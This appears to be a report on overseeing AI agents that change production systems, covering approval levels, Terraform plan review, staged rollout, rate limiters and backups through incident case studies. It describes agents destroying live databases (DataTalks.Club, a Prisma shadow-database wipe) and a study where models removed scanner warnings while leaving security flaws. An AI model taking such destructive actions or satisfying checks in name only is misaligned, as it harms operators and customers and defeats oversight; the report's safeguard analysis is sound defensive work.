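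A proven history of success is also harder for an agent to acquire. Suppose it has cleaned up 300 tenants without a mistake. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 tenants that is 1%, or 20 mistakes in a job covering 2,000. Lowering that upper limit to one mistake per 2,000 tenants would take about 6,000 removals without a mistake, three times as many as the job contains.

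The record may also stop applying when the company changes the agent. At Google Cloud, an engineer who substantially alters code after approval must get it reviewed again. A similar rule for agents would cancel a standing approval when the company replaced the agent's model, rewrote its instructions or gave it new tools. Since companies change models often, some agents might never build a long enough record.

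Some companies try to predict which changes will fail so they can review those more closely. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes an attempt at Prime Video, where about 5% of changes to production code led to incidents serious enough for a formal review. The researchers trained a program to estimate a change's risk from the edited code. *Learning from Change* (2026) applies a related method to financial IT, using records of earlier changes that caused incidents. Both methods need a specific change to examine, and an agent doesn't provide one until it proposes its next action.

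### Google's autonomy levels and the timing of risk checks

Google assesses the risk at that point. In their white paper on Google's practice, Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for the agents that help run its services:

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the action | Who carries it out | Who directs a response with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
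| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. The step from L2 to L3 matters most for approval, because at L3 and above no person reviews an action before the agent takes it.

Google bases the risk level on both the kind of action and current conditions, including other deployments in progress, open incidents and the time of day. Its example is draining a cell, which means removing a group of machines from the load balancer so that other groups take over its traffic. This may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak.

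Suppose five cells can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 60. If the agent drains one, the other four can manage the resulting 75 requests each. At the peak, each cell receives 90, so draining one leaves the other four with 112.5 each and overloads them all. Unconditional approval to drain a cell would therefore be reasonable at the lower load but disastrous at the peak. Approval to drain a cell only if the others have enough spare capacity would cover both cases, provided that something measured that capacity at the time.

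At Google, that is the job of a separate system called Actus. An agent can't drain a cell directly and has to send Actus a request, which Actus handles as follows:

1. It turns the request into a specific plan.
2. It simulates the action to predict the effects.
3. It confirms that the action relates to an open incident.
4. It looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
5. If the agent asked to act at L3 but the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

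The fourth step does some of a change board's work, but seconds before the action rather than days before. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for companies' agents, would add a check that the action falls within the company's permitted hours for changes, and would hold any action whose likely impact is uncertain.

Google widens an agent's authority in stages. An agent that can change production starts at L2, where people approve its proposals. It moves up only for specific, well-defined situations, after a sustained and statistically significant record of success. Google measures success by comparing the agent's proposals with solutions that human experts have verified for real incidents. A proposal counts as correct only if it matches exactly, including the program and version to restore, so a vague suggestion to go back to an earlier version fails.

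The white paper does not state the success rate an agent must reach or how often Actus wrongly allows a risky action at L3. Public evidence is thin elsewhere too. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of research on AI in operations, found weaker evidence for higher levels of authority. It recommends granting authority based on an agent's verified recoveries and side effects, not on how fluently it explains itself.

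The fallback to L2 also depends on the engineer who receives the request. Actus involves her when conditions are unusual, when she is likely to be busiest. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents in network and IT operations, warns that human approval can fail under time pressure. It found no study focused mainly on how people perform alongside such agents over the long term. Google's design may work well, but nobody has published evidence that engineers catch the mistakes in requests that Actus refers to them.

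Google's approach also suits some jobs better than others. Draining a cell is easy to reverse, and its main risk depends on spare capacity, which software can measure. Actus has no comparable measurement to show whether a table contains invoices a customer will need.

### Three versions of the removal job

The invented company could remove the add-on with a script, with an agent that hides tables, or with an agent that deletes them.

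The script works only in tenants that never modified the add-on, and it deletes the same list of files and settings in each. The first removal is a normal change. If the company retires add-ons regularly and the procedure keeps working, later removals can be standard changes. The approval should state how many tenants the script may change at once, because a board that approved the procedure for one tenant has not accepted the risk of running it in 1,900 tenants in an afternoon.

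In the second version, an agent examines each tenant and hides the tables it classifies as leftovers. Fixed code prevents it from deleting anything, and customers can restore a hidden table themselves. If the agent hides the invoices in the 1,400th tenant, the customer is annoyed but gets them back. The company could reasonably treat this as a standard change once it has tested the restore function and the agent has a good record. It would need to limit how many tenants the agent changes in an hour, because hiding the invoices of 2,000 firms on the day their taxes were due would cause serious problems.

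The agent in the third version deletes tables permanently, so this is a normal change however often the agent has succeeded before. The board can approve the purpose, the list of tenants and the date, and make sure the billing team isn't moving invoices that week. It can't approve the deletions, because nobody knows yet what they are. The agent should work at Google's L2, where a person approves the deletions it proposes, except for tables that fixed code can match exactly to the add-on's original design.

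If attackers were using a flaw in the add-on to break into tenants, the company could treat removing the add-on as an emergency change. But switching it off would stop the attacks, so deleting its tables could wait for a normal review.

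## Reviewing infrastructure code and its plan before it runs

A change board can't judge an agent's deletions until someone knows what they are, so a company can make the agent write down every change before making any. Engineers already work this way with *infrastructure as code*. They describe servers, networks and permissions in files, colleagues review the files like program code, and a tool applies them. Google Cloud's *Automate and manage change* (2024) recommends the practice because people can read the files, the results are the same whoever runs the tool, and stored versions show who changed what.

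### From files to a plan

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put the market share of Terraform, the leading tool, at 62%. A change made with Terraform goes through this cycle:

1. Engineers edit the files that describe the systems they want.
2. Terraform reads its *state record*, a list of the resources it manages and their current settings.
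3. It compares the files with the record and the live resources, then prints a *plan* of what it would add, change and delete.
4. A reviewer reads the files and the plan and approves them.
5. Terraform applies the plan and updates the record.

Suppose an engineer at the invented company wants to encrypt the billing database. She changes one line in a file from `encrypted = no` to `encrypted = yes`, and the tool prints this invented plan:

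```
billing_database must be replaced
  - destroy existing database
  + create new database
      encrypted: no -> yes   (forces replacement)

Summary: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy
```

The edited line changes the database's encryption setting, which this cloud doesn't allow after a database is created. The tool can match the file only by destroying the old database and creating an empty one. A colleague who read only the file would probably approve the edit, because it looks like a security improvement. The reviewer has to notice "must be replaced" and "1 to destroy" in the plan, and that no step copies the data across. She should reject the plan and ask for an encrypted copy that takes over before anyone deletes the original.

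### Policy as code

Reviewers miss many faults, so companies also write rules that a program applies to every plan, a practice known as *policy as code*. One rule might reject any plan that deletes a database. Another might hold any plan that changes more than 50 tenants until a senior engineer approves it. The first rule would have stopped the billing plan even if a tired reviewer had approved it.

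A poorly chosen rule may detect a sign of a flaw but miss the flaw itself. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested how well three older models repaired security flaws that a scanner had found in Terraform files. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the scanner's warning in 83.3% of 96 repairs. Only 39.6% of the repairs produced a valid plan, partly because the test environment lacked components that some files needed. The researchers could compare the plans before and after 14 repairs to real-world files, and they judged that 10 of these repairs had removed the warning but left the flaw in place. In one recurring case, the model rearranged a permission that covered every resource, and the scanner no longer recognised it.

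Fourteen repairs are a small sample, but the other two models did much the same. Rules about what a plan will do are harder to satisfy in name only than rules about how a file is worded, because a plan either takes an action, such as deleting the billing database, or doesn't.

### Applying exactly what the reviewer approved

Suppose a reviewer approves a plan at 10 a.m. and an engineer runs the tool at noon. If the tool generates a new plan then, it will include any changes colleagues have made to the files since 10, perhaps including a deletion the reviewer never saw. The engineer should therefore save the approved plan and apply the saved copy. Terraform supports this, and will not apply a saved plan if the state record has changed since the plan was created.

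This check misses changes that people make outside Terraform, because those don't alter the record. Such changes cause *drift*, a mismatch between the files and the live systems. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider, who described engineers bypassing the files to fix an outage, try out performance settings or switch on extra logging. If an engineer enlarges a database by hand during an outage, the next plan will include shrinking it again, and a reviewer who never heard about the outage may approve the change. If she creates a new server by hand, the plan won't include it, because Terraform checks only the resources in its record.

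Yang and colleagues built an agent that reads the cloud's log of operations, infers what people changed and updates the files to match. In 372 test cases, its first attempt was right 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a standard Claude agent. A 20% error rate is too high for updates to be applied without review. Given three attempts, the agent succeeded at least once in 97% of cases, but someone still has to recognise which attempt is right.

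A tool can also check the live system immediately before it acts. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes how Prisma 8, a tool for changing the structure of databases, does this. Each database has a marker identifying its current version, and each planned change specifies the version it starts from. If the two don't match, Prisma does not start the change. It also checks before each step that the database is in the expected condition, and afterwards that the step worked. The drawback is that a plan may go out of date while it waits for approval, and then someone has to make and review a new one.

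Another reason to save the plan is that an AI agent may write different files if it repeats the task after approval. A separate program should apply the saved plan, and the agent should have no credential that lets it make the changes itself.

### What a plan adds when an agent does the work

A plan lets someone review an agent's work in advance, much as code review does for ordinary automation. The reviewer only has to judge the plan, however the agent investigated to produce it. After she approves the plan, fixed software carries it out without making any further choices.

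In the add-on job, the agent could examine all 2,000 tenants with read-only access and list every table it wants to delete. Someone reading the list could then catch the invoices table in the 1,400th tenant before it is deleted, which someone who approved the job at the start could not have done. Fixed code should add each table's row count and the date of its last change, since a reviewer can't tell much from a name like `archive_2`. The program that carries out the deletions should skip any table that has changed since the agent made the list.

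Some work doesn't fit into one plan. An agent that investigates an outage may need to restart a server and see what happens before it can choose the next step. It would have to submit several small plans and wait for each to be approved, which takes time during an emergency. Reviewing plans also doesn't reduce the risks of wide read access.

### The loss of the DataTalks.Club database

On February 26, 2026, an AI agent destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club's online courses. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives a first-hand account under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform files that managed the course platform, although the agent advised him to keep them separate. Events then went as follows:

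1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state record on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the platform as if it didn't exist and began to create everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to find and delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder, including the record, to the new computer.
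4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler", and Grigorev let it.

Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. The database covered two and a half years of students' work, and one of its tables held 1,943,200 rows.

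`terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state record lists, so a reviewer has to know which record the command will use. Here it used an old record and removed production. The newer record would have limited it to what the cancelled run had created.

Reading the plans would have given Grigorev two chances to prevent the loss. The first plan proposed creating systems that already existed, and a plan for the destroy command would have listed the live database. He knew how to read them. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he covers Terraform in the courses he teaches. But he had let the agent run the plan, apply and destroy commands, which he says "removed the last safety layer".

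Grigorev now reads every plan and runs Terraform commands himself. He has moved the state record to shared storage and switched on deletion protection. He has also set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, which would help even if he misread a plan. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.

### A planning command that erased a live database

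Grigorev is right to apply the rule to all Terraform commands, because a command meant only for planning can also do damage. In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let the model run commands and repair the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, retells the developer's account from Reddit.

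The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in older versions of Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma wipes a disposable *shadow database* and replays the project's past changes in it. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated history. Two tables missing from this history disappeared entirely. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

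The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the developer as saying all this happened within ten minutes. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Many companies would let an agent make plans freely and require approval only to apply them. That rule would have allowed this command, but a read-only credential for planning would have stopped Prisma from wiping the tables.

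Madden, writing for Prisma's maker, argues that such losses are failures of tools and "aren't really agent failures." He says older tools often print a warning together with the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. It calculates changes by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. For a change that destroys data, it asks for approval of the specific deletions in the current plan, whereas the older option accepted any loss.

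These are good changes, but Madden understates the agent's role. The agent supplied the wrong address, and the developer had given it access to production. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database's credentials from connecting directly and running arbitrary commands. Prisma is preparing a service that would apply changes remotely, so that neither the agent nor its user would need those credentials.

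Like a safe proxy, plan review only works if the agent can't bypass it. At DataTalks.Club, the agent could delete resources through AWS's command-line tool without a Terraform plan, and it did so for a while.

### Large plans and missing data

If the agent in the add-on job proposes deleting three tables in each of 2,000 tenants, its plan lists 6,000 deletions. A reviewer who scrolls through them is unlikely to notice the one table of invoices. Software can sort the list to put tables with recent changes or unusual names at the top. But if the sorting rules don't pick out the invoices, she still has to search thousands of similar lines. Splitting the plan into batches of 50 tenants would make each batch readable, but somebody would then have to read 40 of them.

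A plan can also be short because it leaves changes out. Terraform usually manages the database server but not the tables inside it, so an ordinary Terraform plan for the add-on job might show no changes. A plan to install a new version of a program would show one change, even if that version deletes old records when it starts. The company needs a plan that lists the tables, either from a database tool such as Prisma or from software it writes for the job.

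### How well models write infrastructure code

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, gave models 186 Terraform tasks. A solution passed if Terraform accepted the code, it produced a plan, and the plan met a written policy for the task. The results depended heavily on the help each model received:

| Model and help | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
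| GPT-4o, one attempt | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o, with documentation | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o, with documentation, error messages and up to three retries | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o, with all of that and the text of the policy | 93.0% |

Showing a model the policy helps it comply, but *TerraProbe* suggests that a model can also pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. A company could show the agent most of its rules but withhold some checks, particularly those on deletions.

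Many failures in these tests are harmless. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote valid code 85.3% of the time, and 73.1% of that code produced a plan. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 planning failures came from variables without a value, an error that stops Terraform before it changes anything. An agent does more harm when its code produces a valid plan for the wrong change.

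Older benchmark scores can mislead. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of the reference answers in an earlier version of Jouini's benchmark produced a valid plan. Jouini corrected the tasks and rechecked the answers. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on edits to existing AWS infrastructure code, which is closer to everyday work. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of 100 tasks, but it is now several generations old.

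*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compared the security of infrastructure code written by models with that of 634 templates written by people. For files of similar size, the models' code had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner warnings per resource. About half the prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but even without those prompts, every model's code had at least 2.4 times the human rate. The gap was widest for files with one resource and was no longer statistically significant for files with 20 or more. The human templates came from only three public collections, made up partly of reference examples, so ordinary company code may be less secure than this baseline.

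Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 proposed changes on GitHub. The typical change by an agent was about four times as large as one by a person, which makes it harder to review. About a quarter of the agents' removals and migrations could have destroyed something that held data, though the researchers call this figure tentative. Across all changes, they found possible destruction more often in people's work than in agents'.

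The same study also compared agents' and people's changes from the same projects and found wasteful or fragile design at almost the same rate, about 10%. The most common fault was a state record with no shared storage, the weakness that led to the DataTalks.Club loss. It appeared in 7.7% of agents' changes and 7.6% of people's.

Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, asked two models to find security flaws in real infrastructure scripts. GPT-4o found 42% and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 51%. With step-by-step instructions, both found at least 67%. Newer models probably do better, but the gain from instructions suggests that companies should tell any reviewing model what to look for.

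### Access policies in Git

Companies can review permissions in the same way as servers. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system that Microsoft engineers designed for a large cloud network. Each team that owns a tool writes the access policy for that tool in a file. The file is stored in Git, which keeps every version, and designated reviewers must approve each change. A simplified policy from their example reads:

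```
tool: TopologyService
owner: topology team
Reader: may call GetDeviceInfo and QueryGraph
Writer: everything a Reader may do, plus UpdateConfig,
        except in environments that start with "prod-"
```

The case for this arrangement is that the team that runs a tool knows best which of its operations are dangerous. Malik and colleagues, who designed the system, report that after policies moved from a central group to these teams, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. They also report that in eight months there were no unauthorised changes to live systems and all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges were blocked. These results suggest that the system enforced its policies, but they don't show that the policies were right, and the designers acknowledge that some teams may lack the expertise to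 write good ones.

An approved policy takes effect within 30 seconds, so whoever approves the file is in effect granting access. The reviewer may not see how much access, because other teams can build their own roles on top of the Reader role, and a line added to Reader gives all of those roles a new permission. A plan that lists each person and agent whose access would change would show the reviewer the full effect. This would be especially useful for agents' proposals, since Barrak and colleagues found that 24.1% of agents' additions to existing infrastructure broadened permissions.

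The design applies the intersection rule to agents and also bars them from changing core systems or network devices directly. For such changes, an agent has to request a *playbook*, a workflow with fixed steps that engineers have reviewed and given limited write access. The invented company could write a playbook that deletes a named table in a named tenant. The agent would still choose the table, so a reviewed playbook would delete the wrong data if the agent named the wrong table. Atlassian had a similar failure in 2022, when a reviewed script deleted customers' sites after staff gave it the wrong identifiers.

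## Limiting damage across many customers

Review and planning make faults rarer, but a company that runs one job in 2,000 tenants has to assume that some will still get through. The damage then depends on how many tenants a fault reaches before somebody stops the job and on whether the company can undo the harm, both of which were problems for Atlassian in 2022.

### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites

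Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. Each customer has a *site*, which contains its products, user accounts and add-on apps. After Atlassian built the features of an app called Insight into one of its own products, it wanted to remove the old standalone app from the sites that still had it. This job was almost the same as the invented add-on example, except that a conventional script did the work.

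Atlassian (2022) describes the events in its post-incident review:

1. Staff collected correct identifiers for the app on 30 sites. Then, after a misunderstanding between the team that requested the deletion and the team that ran it, the requesting team supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app.
2. Engineers ran the script on the first 30 sites, and it removed only the app.
3. At 07:38 UTC on April 5, they started it on a further 883 sites. The deletion interface accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and it deleted whatever the identifier referred to without any warning.
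4. A customer reported a problem at 07:46. The script finished at 08:01, 23 minutes after it started, having deleted all 883 sites. They belonged to 775 customers.
5. Atlassian declared a major incident at 08:17 and confirmed at 08:53 that the script was the cause.

Atlassian had controls at every stage, but nobody compared the identifiers with the purpose of the job.

| Control | Where it fell short |
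|---|---|
| Review by colleagues | Reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to |
| Trial in a test environment | The identifiers did not exist there, so the trial could not show that they were wrong |
| First run on 30 live sites | This run used correct identifiers |
| Monitoring | The script deleted the sites through a standard workflow, which set off no alarm |
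| Backups | Atlassian could restore a single site or a whole data store, but had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites |

If the interface had used separate commands to remove apps and sites, the script would have failed at the first wrong identifier. A plan that listed each deletion by type would also have exposed the mistake.

Atlassian reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, because it kept backups for 30 days. Restoring the data was much harder, because each data store held many customers' records and other customers were still using it. Engineers could not return the whole store to an earlier state, so they had to extract each deleted customer's records and put them back.

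Their first method created a new site for each deleted one and took about 70 steps. A new site had new identifiers, and many other systems still referred to the old ones. At that pace, full restoration would have taken three weeks. On April 9, engineers proposed reusing the old identifiers, which cut the process to about 30 steps, many of which could run in parallel. The last customers got their sites back on April 18, after up to 14 days without them.

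The script had also deleted the site administrators' contact details, so Atlassian could not reach many of the people affected. Most of them could not use the normal support form either, because it required the address of a working site.

Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions immediately. It promised to test any future deletion on its own sites first, extend it to customers in stages and have a tested way to reverse it. In a later update, Atlassian reported that it had reduced the number of services allowed to delete sites and had set up a way to recover customers' contact details. It also planned quarterly drills, starting with a simulated deletion as large as the real one. In the next update, Atlassian described a feature it was still building that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, during which administrators could ask for it back.

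Most of these changes limit or reverse damage and would not prevent another wrong list. That seems sensible, because the next bad input will probably be wrong in some other way.

### The arithmetic of staged rollout

In a *staged rollout*, a company makes a change in a small first group, the canary, and moves on to larger groups only if it finds nothing wrong. Suppose the invented company removes the add-on from its 2,000 tenants in waves of 20, 200 and 1,780, and a fault in the agent's instructions damages every tenant the agent works in. After each wave, the company has an 80% chance of noticing the fault and stopping.

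- The first wave always runs and damages 20 tenants.
- The second runs only if the company misses the fault once, so it adds 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the expected damage.
- The third runs only if the company misses the fault twice, so it adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,780 ≈ 71.

The expected damage is about 131 tenants, compared with 2,000 if the company had changed them all at once. More than half of the 131 comes from the last wave, because the fault has a 4% chance of reaching everyone. Forty waves of 50 tenants would reduce the expected damage to about 63, but if the company waits a day after each wave to look for problems, the job would take 40 days instead of three.

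The calculation assumes that the company is no more likely to miss the fault in one wave if it missed it in the wave before. In practice, the same blind spot often affects every wave. Atlassian's monitoring would not have detected a deleted site in any of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's monitoring cannot detect the fault, and that otherwise it always detects the fault after the first wave. The expected damage is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 416 tenants.

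Staging also depends on the early waves using the same kind of inputs as the later ones:

| Which waves have faulty inputs | Expected number of damaged tenants |
|---|---|
| All three | 131 |
| Only the second and third | 200 + 0.2 × 1,780 = 556 |
| Only the third | 1,780 |

In the last case, the job damages every tenant whose inputs were faulty, so staging protects none of them. This happened at Atlassian, where the 30 early sites had correct identifiers and the other 883 did not. If engineers had completed the list first and then drawn 30 sites from it at random, the first run would probably have deleted about 30 sites. The incident would still have been serious, but much smaller.

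An AI agent makes this harder because it produces many of its own inputs, deciding afresh in each tenant which tables to delete. Early waves can expose a mistake that the agent repeats everywhere, such as misreading its instructions, but they are much less likely to expose one that depends on how a particular customer arranged its data. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 tenants have an invoices table that the agent would take for a leftover. A random first wave of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The company could improve its chances by adding the tenants with the most heavily customised tables to the first wave.

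It also has to wait long enough for someone to notice a problem. A customer who opens old invoices only at the end of the quarter will not report missing ones until then.

### Rate limiters outside the job

A schedule of waves limits damage only if the job cannot run ahead of it. A rate limiter enforces the schedule by blocking further changes once the job has reached its quota. Barrett and colleagues recommend building the limiter separately from the automation it controls. They add that one limiter can cover new configuration files, software updates and restarts on the same web servers. A shared limiter can also stop several jobs that are each slow enough on their own from changing too many systems together.

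Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. Under a limit of 30 sites an hour, it would have deleted about 38 in total by 08:53, when engineers found the cause. They might have taken longer to find it, because fewer customers would have complained. A correct run would also have taken more than 29 hours under the limit, but that delay is acceptable for removing an obsolete app.

The limiter has to count all running copies of an agent together. Otherwise, an agent that starts 1,000 copies of itself gets 1,000 quotas. The limiter also has to count the tenants or records that would change, because a few requests can do a lot of harm. At PocketOS, one request deleted the production database. The agent should not have permission to raise its own limit.

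A limiter can slow harmful work without recognising it as harmful. It therefore protects against kinds of fault nobody foresaw, but only if someone is watching the results.

### The DynamoDB outage

AWS's outage of October 2025 involved no AI, and the automation behind it had been built to be resilient. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for the directory, listing the load balancers that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. On the night of October 19, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, they interfered with one another:

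1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the old plan that had just come back into use.
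5. The directory entry for DynamoDB was now empty. The deletion had also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could repair it.

Engineers had to correct the entry by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began. By then the problem had spread to the systems that start new servers. From 5:30 a.m., delays in connecting new servers to the network caused errors in load balancers, and the disruption lasted until that afternoon.

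Two weak checks combined to cause the outage. The Enactor checked its plan only once, at the start, and the result was out of date by the time it mattered. The clean-up selected plans by age alone, without checking whether they were in use. The add-on job could fail in both ways if a customer began using a table after the agent had listed it as unused, which is another reason to check each table again just before deleting it.

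Having three Enactors protected AWS if one failed, but it did not limit the damage one could do, because all three could change the same entry. Separating regions limited the damage more, because customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But some effects crossed regions. AWS's data warehouse service, Redshift, looked up users' groups through an interface in Northern Virginia, so some Redshift customers around the world could not sign in.

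Afterwards, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a form of rate limiter for its load balancers, which had taken working capacity out of service during the outage because of unreliable health checks. The new "velocity control" caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, even if the checks are wrong.

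### Counting damage by agents

AI agents cause similar damage, though nobody has a reliable count. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. The report comes from Cyera, a data security company that has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product called Agent Guardian.

The researchers collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, AI safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used a series of prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify damage by agents and group it, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including the 188 without an attacker.

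The report describes three categories: weak access controls or bypassed safeguards (59 cases), exposed data or secrets (22) and real-world damage (137). These add up to 218, not 188, and the report does not explain the difference. Deletion was the largest group within real-world damage, with 65 cases. Most of these involved coding agents that could act without anyone's confirmation.

The report selects some of its examples loosely. One is a user's complaint on GitHub that an agent moved about 1,446 units of a cryptocurrency between the user's own wallets, which are not a company's production system. The report also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Railway recovered that data.

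Reported cases rose sharply from December 2025, after 27 in the previous 11 months. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to wider use of coding agents, but more use and more publicity would produce more reports even if agents were becoming safer. Nobody knows how many jobs agents finished without harm, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are better evidence that agents have repeatedly deleted things by mistake, so making deletions reversible is a good place to start.

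### Delayed deletion and separate backups

*Soft deletion* hides data from users immediately but destroys it only after a delay. Google's 2016 book chapter *Data Integrity* lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays. In Google's experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days, so it sees little reason to wait longer.

Google also found that the worst sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing system, especially in bulk data-processing jobs. An agent entering a customer's tenant for the first time is similarly unfamiliar with the system there.

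A delay helps only if the program making the mistake cannot skip it. Google therefore suggests *lazy deletion*, a further delay built into the storage system itself. When an application deletes data, it loses access immediately, but the storage provider keeps a copy for up to a few weeks. An agent could then have full permission to delete a table and still be unable to destroy it. Google Cloud includes a soft-deletion stage in its own deletion process.

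If an agent deletes a customer's invoices and the company waits 30 days before erasing them permanently, the customer has 30 days to notice. A customer that opens its invoices once a quarter may notice too late, so the company should set the delay by how often customers use the data. Keeping a few thousand old tables for 100 days costs little, but storing large volumes of short-lived data becomes expensive. A company that has promised to destroy personal data promptly also cannot keep it hidden for months. The delay doesn't protect secrets that an agent has already published.

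Backups let companies recover from mistakes that people discover later. Some companies rely instead on *replication*, which keeps the same data on several machines, but Google warns that this copies an accidental deletion to every machine, probably before anyone can intervene. Backups also have to be stored where the job cannot delete them, and the ones PocketOS could see were not.

Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest ones involved slow, small-scale damage discovered weeks or months after the fault began. By then, customers have added new records, so engineers have to merge the old data with the new. A rate limiter can make this worse by turning a sudden, obvious loss into a gradual one that goes unnoticed.

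Atlassian's experience also suggests limiting the size of a wave to what the company can restore. Suppose the invented company can restore 50 tenants a day and wants no customer to be without data for longer than a day. It should never change more than 50 tenants before checking the results, however good its monitoring is. If a fault damaged all 1,780 tenants in the third wave, the company would need 36 days to restore them.

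### A separate credential for each tenant

The company can also divide the agent's access by tenant. A separate program would give the agent a credential that works only in tenant 12, then replace it with one for tenant 13 when the agent moves on. If the agent confuses tenant 12 with tenant 21 and tries to delete something there, the system refuses. The same program can act as the rate limiter by issuing credentials for only the first 20 tenants until someone has checked the results.

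Microsoft has done related work on access between its own programs. A post by one of its deputy security chiefs, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025), describes cases in which one program could obtain customers' content from another without proof that any user had asked for it. Such a program could impersonate any user of the service, and so could an attacker who broke into it or stole its credentials.

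More than 200 engineers helped Microsoft remove over 1,000 of these cases. A program that needs to read certain sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, now gets permission for only those sites. Microsoft often had to redesign the underlying systems, which may explain why companies put such work off.

Separate credentials limit the harm from one misdirected command or one stolen credential, but they don't reduce the number of tenants the agent changes over the whole job. The program that issues the credentials can still reach every tenant, and each tenant's protection depends on the system checking where a credential is valid.

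### Hidden authority in Entra ID

That check was missing from part of Entra ID, the Microsoft service that many organisations use to manage user identities and sign-ins. Each organisation has its own tenant. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in any other organisation's tenant, including its most powerful administrators.

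The Stack explains that the flaw involved *actor tokens*, which Microsoft's services used to act for users when communicating with one another. An older programming interface failed to validate these tokens properly and accepted them across tenants. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. They bypassed customers' sign-in restrictions, and Microsoft kept no log of issuing them.

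Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide within three days. The Stack gives the flaw's severity as 9 out of 10, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), lists it as 10. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of abuse. But Mollema could read data in a tenant without leaving a trace in that tenant's own logs, so Microsoft's finding is reassuring only to the extent that its remaining logs would have shown abuse.

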